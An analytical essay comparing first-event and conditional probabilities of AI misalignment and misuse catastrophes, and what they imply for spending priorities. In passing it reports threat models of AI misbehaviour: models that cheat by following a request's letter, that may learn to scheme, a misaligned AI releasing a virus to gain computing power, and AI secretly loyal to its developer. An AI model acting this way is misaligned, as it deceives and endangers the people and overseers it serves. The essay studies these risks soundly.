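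Soares's 90% covers only misalignment. He wrote that he could also list misuse disasters that might follow if people cleared all the hurdles. He left them out because he would then feel fairly optimistic about the people in charge, and the remaining risks seemed "much more moderate and tractable".

This reasoning combines an arithmetic limit with an optimistic belief about the futures that survive misalignment. If misalignment ends 90% of futures, misuse after that point can account for at most 10%, however dangerous it is. Optimism about the surviving futures lowers the figure further. Misuse has a first-event probability of 5% if it would cause a catastrophe in half of those futures, and 1% if it would do so in a tenth of them.

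Soares's post also suggests why the survivors might be unusually safe from misuse. He expects success at the different hurdles to be correlated, since a humanity competent enough to clear one is more likely to clear the others. Suppose that institutions are competent in 10 of 100 futures, where misuse has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and incompetent in the other 90, where it has a 60% chance. The average chance across all 100 futures is 55%. If only five futures survive misalignment, all of them with competent institutions, the chance of a misuse catastrophe among the survivors is 10%, and the first-event probability of misuse is 0.5%. Applying the 55% average to the survivors would instead give 2.75%.

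### Separating the argument from the arithmetic

MIRI's argument is a claim about dependence between the two pathways. Assume that somebody builds a superintelligence. Let c be the chance that someone can steer it, and u the chance that people then misuse it to cause an existential catastrophe. If nobody can misuse an AI that nobody can steer, the probability of such a catastrophe is

c × u.

With c = 5% and u = 20%, this is 1%, the same as the pessimist's figure in the first table. But in the table, misuse was possible in every future and misalignment happened first, whereas according to MIRI's argument, misuse was never possible in the other 95% of futures.

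The two explanations lead to different results if some AIs that nobody can steer do no lasting harm. Suppose that in 15 of those 95 futures, the operators notice the problem and switch the AI off in time. Misalignment then causes a catastrophe in 80 futures, and 20 survive. If misuse is possible in all 20, a 20% chance of a misuse catastrophe in each would produce about four. If misuse is possible only in the five futures with a steerable AI, the same chance would produce about one, so the probability of a misuse catastrophe among the surviving futures is 5% instead of 20%.

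The dependence also rules out some orders. Misuse of a superintelligence can't come first in futures where nobody can steer one, so its probability can't exceed c, the probability that somebody can. Reversing the order therefore can't raise it to 20%.

This makes MIRI's argument a better reason for a small figure than the order of events alone. But it assumes that people could not use any weaker AI to cause an existential catastrophe, and that people who cannot fully align a superintelligence cannot use it for anything catastrophic either.

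### Misuse before superintelligence

People can already largely direct the AI they have. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* argues that progress towards AGI is incremental, and that each new system starts in one research group and soon reaches everyone else. Its author considers the real existential risk to be people's deliberate use of power, whether stupid or selfish. In a related criticism, Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book says they do not settle what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

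Soares's post has a similar gap. He considers misuse only after people have cleared every alignment hurdle, so he gives no estimate for a misuse catastrophe that happens earlier. If e is the probability of such a catastrophe, the first-event probability of misuse becomes

e + (1 − e) × c × u.

Here c is the chance that someone can steer the superintelligence if no misuse catastrophe comes first. For a pessimist with c = 5% and u = 20%, an early risk of 5% raises the total misuse risk from 1% to 5.95%. Five of those 5.95 percentage points come from AI too weak for MIRI's argument to apply.

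The size of the early risk depends mainly on which weapons AI makes easier to build, and when. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin identifies biological weapons and cyberattacks as the near-term dangers. Martin places autonomous drones, automated military command and faster weapons research later, and nanoweapons and orbital weapons later still.

Cyberattacks may be the less worrying of the two near-term dangers. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, because it makes bugs cheaper to fix and can give even a small organisation round-the-clock security staff. Attackers may benefit first, though, because they adopt new tools sooner.

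Barak is less sure about biology. An attacker has to get materials, make the weapon and spread it, all without being caught. But many people may be able to get the materials and equipment, which would leave knowledge as the main obstacle. Open models keep improving, so companies cannot withhold that knowledge forever. Barak regards refusals by AI models as a way to gain time for better screening of DNA orders, earlier detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines. Barnett and Scher are more pessimistic, because biological weapons appear much easier to build than to defend against.

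The experimental evidence is mixed on whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two 2024 studies in which people planned an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Neither study found a significant difference in how viable the plans were. Those models were much weaker than today's, and the paper also cites 2025 reports from Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that newer models give more useful help. An attacker would still need laboratory skills and equipment to turn a plan into a weapon.

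Pessimists can reply that even a terrible attack would probably be survivable. A pandemic that killed a billion people would add nothing to the first-event probability of an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered. The superforecasters of 2022 thought engineered pathogens were 80 times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to cause extinction. They put the probability of extinction at 0.01%, and at that level the early risk from biology hardly matters.

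Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics over the next century suggests that misuse may not be negligible. If AI played a decisive part in a third of that risk, and all of that third came before superintelligence, e would be about 1.1%, slightly more than the pessimist's 1% for misuse of superintelligence.

However, a pathogen can come from a misaligned AI rather than from human misuse. In one scenario from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which Barak summarises, a misaligned AI creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it more computing power.

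### How much control a coup would need

The second assumption behind MIRI's argument is that people can use a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe only if it is aligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung partly agree, but point out that alignment comes in degrees. They call an AI *statically* aligned if its goals match its operators' goals now, and *dynamically* aligned if they continue to match when the operators change their minds. A long campaign to seize and hold power seems to need dynamic alignment, but partial alignment may be enough for a single catastrophic act. In the worst case, an alignment method could do little to prevent an AI takeover but make misuse much easier.

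Barak thinks current AI has only "bounded misalignment". A model may misunderstand a request, or cheat by following its letter and ignoring its purpose, but it generally does not pretend to help while working towards an unrelated goal. Such an AI isn't fully aligned, but it could still be very useful to a would-be dictator. Barak worries about governments replacing officials with AI that would never leak, resign or blow the whistle when ordered to go after political opponents, a role that requires little more than obedience at routine work.

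MIRI would not expect this obedience to last. It argues that training changes an AI's surface behavior without giving it the intended goals, and that many alignment problems will appear only in much more capable systems. Barak also accepts that AI could begin to scheme as it becomes more capable, but thinks careful monitoring should reveal warning signs.

MIRI's argument is more convincing for some kinds of coup than for others:

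| Method | Control that the plotters need |
|---|---|
| Military robots that obey one commander | Obedience until the coup has succeeded |
| Exclusive use of the best AI for hacking, planning and propaganda | Reliable work on separate tasks |
| AI that is secretly loyal to its developer and passes this loyalty on to later systems | A lasting goal that survives training and large gains in capability |

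The third method would require something close to a solution to inner alignment, which MIRI considers far out of reach. The first two need much less and could work with AI that is dangerous in other respects.

The pessimists can also point to the requirement that the loss be permanent. A dictator who kept building more powerful AI would eventually face the same alignment problem as everyone else. If the AI then took over, misalignment would be the cause of the catastrophe, unless humanity had already permanently lost its future at the time of the dictator's coup. But the dictator could ban more powerful AI and use existing systems to watch the population and suppress revolts. If that worked, the dictatorship could be permanent even though nobody had solved alignment.

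Martin considers permanent global totalitarianism unlikely, partly because totalitarian states are rare, and ranks AI-driven war as the biggest misuse threat. The analysis leaves out takeovers by misaligned AI, so a greater danger from misalignment doesn't lower its misuse ratings.

Some authors also put coups in a different category from misuse. Barnett and Scher rate four dangers in each of four possible futures:

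| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as a permanent dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies develop AI with little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| The US government races to build superintelligence | High | Low | High | High |
| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Countries agree to halt dangerous AI development | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

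The misuse rating mainly covers malicious or careless people who gain access to powerful AI. It is "Low" for a government project because such a project would reduce that access, but the rating for lock-in is high. If misuse includes using AI to seize power, some of the lock-in risk belongs under misuse, and "Low" understates the danger.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse "High" in the future that most resembles today's world, although they also regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. They give no percentages, so the two judgments are compatible. Researchers at the institute best known for its pessimism about alignment evidently don't regard misuse as negligible.

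### When one danger changes the other

The probability of misuse conditional on survival may also change with the risk from misalignment. Alignment research could make misuse easier, because the methods that help well-meaning developers control an AI also help malicious ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote the 2022 paper that introduced constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on feedback from an AI instead of from people. The paper acknowledges that the method also makes harmful systems easier to train.

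Suppose alignment research lowers the pessimist's estimate for misalignment from 95% to 50%. That alone raises the first-event probability of misuse from 1% to 10%, as in the first table. If the same research also makes misuse easier and raises its probability among survivors from 20% to 30%, the first-event probability becomes 15%. A reader who saw only the rise from 1% to 15% could not tell how much of it came from misuse becoming easier.

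The trade-off could be avoided. An AI that served the interests of everyone affected by its actions would refuse to help one group subjugate another. But someone would have to build such an AI and keep it that way, and a small amount of extra training can undo the safeguards in current models.

Other changes increase the risks of both misuse and loss of control. Barnett and Scher argue that if more groups have powerful AI, more can misuse it. The spread of AI also makes it harder to coordinate a pause in development, which raises the risk of losing control. Futures with a high risk of misalignment may therefore also have a high risk of misuse, the opposite of what one would expect from MIRI's argument alone.

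Fear of one danger can also lead to another. In one of Martin's scenarios, governments introduce surveillance to stop people from building or using dangerous AI, and the surveillance later becomes permanent. Barak imagines terrorists carrying out an AI-assisted attack that falls short of a catastrophe. The US government panics and restricts new models to national security and AI research, China starts a secret programme of its own, and one side eventually strikes first. The final catastrophe might not have happened without the terrorists, although they did not cause it directly.

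Barak guesses that if the transition to AGI goes badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of this kind rather than a single event. Misuse could then contribute to many catastrophes and still have a low first-event probability, because a forecaster would have to attribute most of them to another cause or to a combination.

### The small figure as a forecast

A pessimist can accept all of this and still defend the 1%. Like Turchin's 9% for AI, it is the correct forecast of what will happen, whereas the 20% mostly describes unlikely futures.

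This reply is right about what the figure means, but the 1% depends heavily on the pessimist's estimate for misalignment. Lowering that estimate from 95% to 90% doubles the figure for misuse to 2%, and raising it to 99% cuts the figure to 0.2%. Neither change requires new evidence about terrorists, dictators or weapons, and the conditional figure stays at 20% in both cases.

A high first-event probability for misalignment also limits the probability of early misuse. If misalignment causes the first catastrophe in more than 90% of futures, all other outcomes, including survival, a coup with weaker AI and an engineered pandemic, have a combined probability below 10%. Soares set misuse aside as a problem for people who have solved alignment. But if his estimate is a first-event probability, it implies that misuse has less than a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future before misaligned AI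 does, and his post gives no argument for that. If the estimate is instead conditional on no earlier catastrophe, it places no limit on early misuse.

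## What each figure says about the value of reducing a risk

The pessimist's 1% may be a correct forecast, but people choosing what to work on need to know how much humanity's chance of survival would rise if one of the dangers became smaller. Humanity survives two independent dangers only by escaping both, so its chance of survival is

S = (1 − a)(1 − m),

where a is the risk from misalignment and m is the risk from misuse conditional on survival, as before. Taking one percentage point off m raises S by (1 − a) points, because less misuse helps only in the futures that escape misalignment. Taking one point off a raises S by (1 − m) points, for the same reason.

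With a = 80% and m = 50%, a point off m adds 0.2 points of survival and a point off a adds 0.5. Removing a danger completely has these effects:

| Danger removed | Chance of survival | Gain | First-event probability, if misalignment comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | – | – |
| Misuse | 20% | 10 points | 10% |
| Misalignment | 50% | 40 points | 80% |
| Both | 100% | 90 points | 90% |

Removing misuse alone yields a gain equal to its first-event probability. Removing misalignment alone yields only half of its first-event probability, because misuse would end 40 of the 80 futures saved from misalignment. These two gains add up to 50 points, and the remaining 40 can be gained only by removing both dangers.

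The order in which the dangers come changes their first-event probabilities but not the gain from removing each one. If misuse came first, removing it would still gain only 10 points, while removing misalignment would gain 40. But the first-event probabilities would be 50% for misuse and 40% for misalignment, which would make misuse look like the better target. A danger's first-event probability equals the gain from removing it only if no other danger could occur afterwards.

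The conditional figure, m, determines the proportional gain from removing the risk of misuse. Removing that risk multiplies the chance of survival by 1 ÷ (1 − m), which is 2 in this example, regardless of how large the risk from misalignment is.

### When a small figure should affect priorities

The optimist, the undecided forecaster and the pessimist all gave misuse a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if humanity survives misalignment. They should still expect very different results from removing it:

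| | Optimist | Undecided | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from misalignment | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of survival now | 76% | 40% | 4% |
| Gain from removing misuse | 19 points | 10 points | 1 point |
| Gain from removing misalignment | 4 points | 40 points | 76 points |

The pessimist's low unconditional figure for misuse therefore matters when setting priorities. If removing either danger would take the same resources, the pessimist should choose misalignment and the optimist should choose misuse, even though they agree on how dangerous misuse would be. But the gain from removing misalignment is 19 percentage points less than the pessimist's 95%.

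The pessimist's priorities should also change if alignment research ends the danger of misalignment, because removing misuse would then be worth 20 points instead of 1. Some work on misuse takes years to prepare, so a pessimist who sees a real chance of solving alignment has a reason to start early.

### How people divide a budget between risks

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) tested whether people take this multiplication into account. In their example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% brings the overall chance to 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% brings it to only 3.2%, although that improvement is eight times as large in percentage points.

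Their model assumes that the chance of surviving each danger rises in proportion to the money spent on it. They define a danger's "addressability" as how much that chance would rise if the whole budget were spent on it. The best plan spends first on the danger with the lowest ratio of current survival chance to addressability. Spending raises that ratio, and once it reaches the next lowest, the plan splits further money between the two dangers so that their ratios stay equal.

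Suppose the chance of surviving misalignment is 20% and the chance of surviving misuse is 50%. A budget of $100 million could add 40 points to either chance, or be split between them for proportional gains. The best plan spends $87.5 million on misalignment and $12.5 million on misuse, which raises each chance to 55% and the chance of surviving both risks to 30.25%. An even split would achieve 28%, and spending everything on misuse only 18%.

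In the experiments, each participant played the director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. Participants divided a hypothetical $100 million among three independent dangers, after reading how likely each was and how much the money would reduce it. The researchers wrote 120 of these tasks and gave each participant six. The results cover 2,072 people in the United States who passed an attention check, 783 of them in the first experiment.

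Participants divided the money too evenly. On a scale from 0 (everything spent on one danger) to about 1.1 (an equal split), the best plans averaged 0.83 and the participants' plans averaged 1.03. Participants tended to spend more where money would achieve more, but they spent too little on the dangers that humanity was least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the answers and estimated that participants gave addressability about 80% of the weight that the best plans required, and the chance of survival only about 27%.

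Participants did not spend everything on the most addressable danger, which they should have done if they were adding the survival chances instead of multiplying them. This counts against adding as a possible explanation.

A second experiment tried two other ways of presenting the problem. One group of 797 people read how much the money would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster, instead of how much it would lower the risk. Another 492 also saw the factor by which spending the whole budget on a danger would multiply the chance of avoiding it. Neither group did better, even though this factor contains all the information in the ratio. The factor may have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other versions.

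Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each with its effect on overall risk, so that they don't have to compare projects one at a time. This would also help readers of AI risk estimates. If a list shows how many points each project takes off "misuse risk" or "misalignment risk", readers still have to do the multiplication that these participants found difficult.

The participants were members of the public, and the researchers want to repeat the study with policymakers. They acknowledge that real spending usually has diminishing returns, which would favour a somewhat more even split than is optimal in their model.

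*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* reports a similar mistake in a separate experiment with smaller risks. Participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction", which would cost them the bonus they had accumulated and any further earnings. They could pay a fixed amount to halve the risk in the current round, and pay again to halve it again. The first payment removes 5 percentage points from a 10% risk but only 1.25 from a 2.5% risk. Participants nevertheless spent too much on the small risks and too little on the larger ones, and went extinct more often than they would have under the best strategy.

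### Why the order of magnitude matters

In a forum discussion of the study by Elga and colleagues, a commenter called Vasco objected that one of its examples used risks of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leave less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all three. Vasco, who considers near-term human extinction very unlikely, argued that if every risk is 10% or less, the chance of surviving the others is close to 1, and adding up the separate reductions in risk is accurate enough.

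Elga largely agreed. With survival chances of 90% and 99%, a small improvement in the lower one produces a 10% larger gain in overall survival than the same improvement in the higher one. With 80% and 99%, the gain is about 24% larger.

Toby Ord had discussed this effect in Appendix D of *The Precipice*, on how risks combine. According to Elga, Ord notes there that it makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero. Ord's estimates are small enough for this to apply. With 10% for unaligned AI and 3.3% for engineered pandemics, reducing the AI risk by one percentage point is worth only about 7% more than reducing the pandemic risk by the same amount.

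With risks of 80% and 50%, cutting the larger risk by one percentage point raises the chance of survival two and a half times as much as cutting the smaller by one point. With the pessimist's 95% and 20%, it raises it 16 times as much. Readers can treat first-event figures as the gains from removing each danger when the total risk is a few per cent, but not when it is 90%.

### Differing costs

The value of reducing a risk by a percentage point also has to be weighed against the cost. If a is 80% and m is 50%, work on misuse is the better investment only if a point off m costs less than two fifths as much as a point off a. For the pessimist, a point off m would have to cost less than a sixteenth as much. The optimist should prefer to reduce misuse even if a point off m costs up to 19% more.

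Nobody knows how hard each risk is to reduce. Ord proposes a "Principle of Proportionality", under which people who have no idea which risks are easier to reduce should divide the world's resources in proportion to each risk's contribution to the total. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord offers no proof, and that the rule seems to come from an article by Owen Cotton-Barratt, where it is only a conjecture. It also argues that some risks may be much easier to reduce than others. Scientists understand biological risks fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation, whereas researchers still disagree about how a catastrophe from unaligned AI would unfold.

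The rule also requires a definition of "contribution". In the example, misuse accounts for 11% of the catastrophes but 20% of the combined gains from removing each danger separately (10 of 50 points). A funder could nearly double the misuse budget by choosing the second measure over the first.

In an endnote, Ord suggests another rule of thumb, that a given effort changes the odds of any event by about the same factor. Reducing a risk by a percentage point would then take the least effort near 50% and much more near 0% or 100%. For the pessimist, cutting the odds of misalignment by a tenth lowers its probability from 95% to 94.5% and raises the chance of survival by 0.42 percentage points. Cutting the odds of misuse by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 0.08 points. Misalignment is still the better target, but its advantage is about five to one, compared with 76 to one when each danger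 is removed completely.

For small changes in the odds, the gains are proportional to a and m, a ratio of 95 to 20 here. If Ord's rule of thumb is right, the conditional figure of 20% is a better guide to spending the next dollar on misuse than the first-event figure of 1%. But the rule is only a heuristic, and a single discovery could solve much of the alignment problem at once.

### Risks that remain in the background

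A project to reduce one risk leaves others unchanged. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) calls these other risks "background risk" and argues that ignoring them inflates the project's estimated value. In the example, someone who forgot about misalignment would expect removing misuse to raise the chance of survival by 50 percentage points, when it would raise it by only 10.

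Thorstad considers many centuries instead of one, which can make the error far larger. He re-examines a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion programme that lowers the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. They assumed that preventing such a catastrophe would allow ten billion people to live on Earth for a million years. In one version of their model, the programme costs $18–50 for each year of human life saved.

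Thorstad splits the risk per century, r, into a biological part, b, and everything else, n, so that r = b + n. If the programme lowers b by 1% in every century, it adds about

10¹² × 0.01b ÷ [r × (r − 0.01b)]

years of human life. When r is 1%, the cost stays at $18–50 per year of life. When r is 20%, it rises to $7,100–20,000, because humanity can then expect to survive only about four more centuries, not ten thousand. If the programme lowers the biological risk only in the present century, the cost is $1,800–5,000 at the lower level of background risk and $35,000–100,000 at the higher one.

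By writing r = b + n, Thorstad assumes that a biological catastrophe and another kind never occur in the same century. People saved from a biological catastrophe would then face no other catastrophe until at least the next century. This assumption hardly matters when b is around 1 in 10,000, but it would be badly wrong for misalignment and misuse at 80% and 50%, because both would occur in 40% of futures.

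These results depend on the risk staying high. Thorstad mostly sets aside the "time of perils" hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies that even a modest chance of reaching that safe period keeps the expected value of reducing risk very large. If the risk were 20% in this century and in each of the next two, and zero afterwards, preventing one percentage point of risk now would add 0.64 points to the chance of reaching safety. Background risk would then lower the value of reducing risk now by about a third, rather than by a factor of hundreds.

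Thorstad's argument is therefore weaker against people who expect the danger from AI to end within a few decades, whether or not it causes a catastrophe. They still have to account for the other dangers in those decades, but S = (1 − a)(1 − m) already includes them.

### When the dangers are connected

These results assume that the dangers are independent. *On the Expected Maximum Deficit and the Optimal Allocation of Reserves* (2026) notes that, for insurers' lines of business, this assumption excludes shocks that hit several lines at once. If the dangers are connected, the gain from removing misalignment depends on q, the share of futures lost to misalignment that misuse would have ended if misalignment had not.

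If misalignment comes first, removing it gains

80 × (1 − q) points.

If the two dangers are independent, q is 50% and removing the earlier one gains 40 points. If they are not, the gain could be anything from zero, if misuse would have ended all 80 futures, to the full 80, if it would have ended none. Removing misuse alone gains 10 points in every case, because it saves only the futures that misuse would have ended. Dependence therefore makes the value of work on the earlier danger much more uncertain than that of work on the later one.

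The value of q also depends on how misalignment is removed. If a technical solution to alignment left people in control of powerful AI, and misuse then ended 70% of the 80 futures, the gain would be 24 points. Preventing anyone from building such AI might gain nearly 80 points.

Correlation can also reduce the value of work on the smaller danger. According to *A critique of The Precipice*, Ord explains in his chapter on combining risks that when risks are highly correlated, the most probable ones contribute disproportionately to the total. If the stand-alone risks were still 80% for misalignment and 50% for misuse, but misuse could strike only in futures where misalignment would strike too, the total risk would be 80%. Removing misuse would not lower that total, while removing misalignment would lower it by 30 percentage points.

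One danger may also cause another. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change, which could raise international tensions and so trigger an AI race. Work on climate change would then lower the risk from AI as well, so counting only the direct risk from climate change would understate the value of that work.

Some projects reduce several risks directly. *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (2025), a study of emergency planning, gives every project a separate multiplier for each danger, where 1 means no effect and smaller numbers mean a greater reduction. Applied to the 80% and 50% risks, multipliers of 0.9 give these results:

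| Project | Misalignment | Misuse | Survival | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces misuse only | 80% | 45% | 11% | 1 point |
| Reduces misalignment only | 72% | 50% | 14% | 4 points |
| Reduces both | 72% | 45% | 15.4% | 5.4 points |

The project that reduces both risks gains slightly more than the other two combined, because in some futures both dangers must be averted. An enforced international halt to dangerous AI development might be such a project, since Barnett and Scher rate the risks of loss of control and misuse as low under a halt.

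Alignment research could lower the risk from misalignment but raise the risk from misuse, if it also makes AI more useful to malicious people. Suppose it cuts the risk from misalignment from 80% to 70%. If the conditional risk of misuse stays at 50%, the chance of survival rises from 10% to 15%. The research does more harm than good only if it raises the conditional risk of misuse above 66.7%. For the optimist, a rise in that risk from 20% to just about 20.8% would cancel the benefit of cutting misalignment from 5% to 4%.
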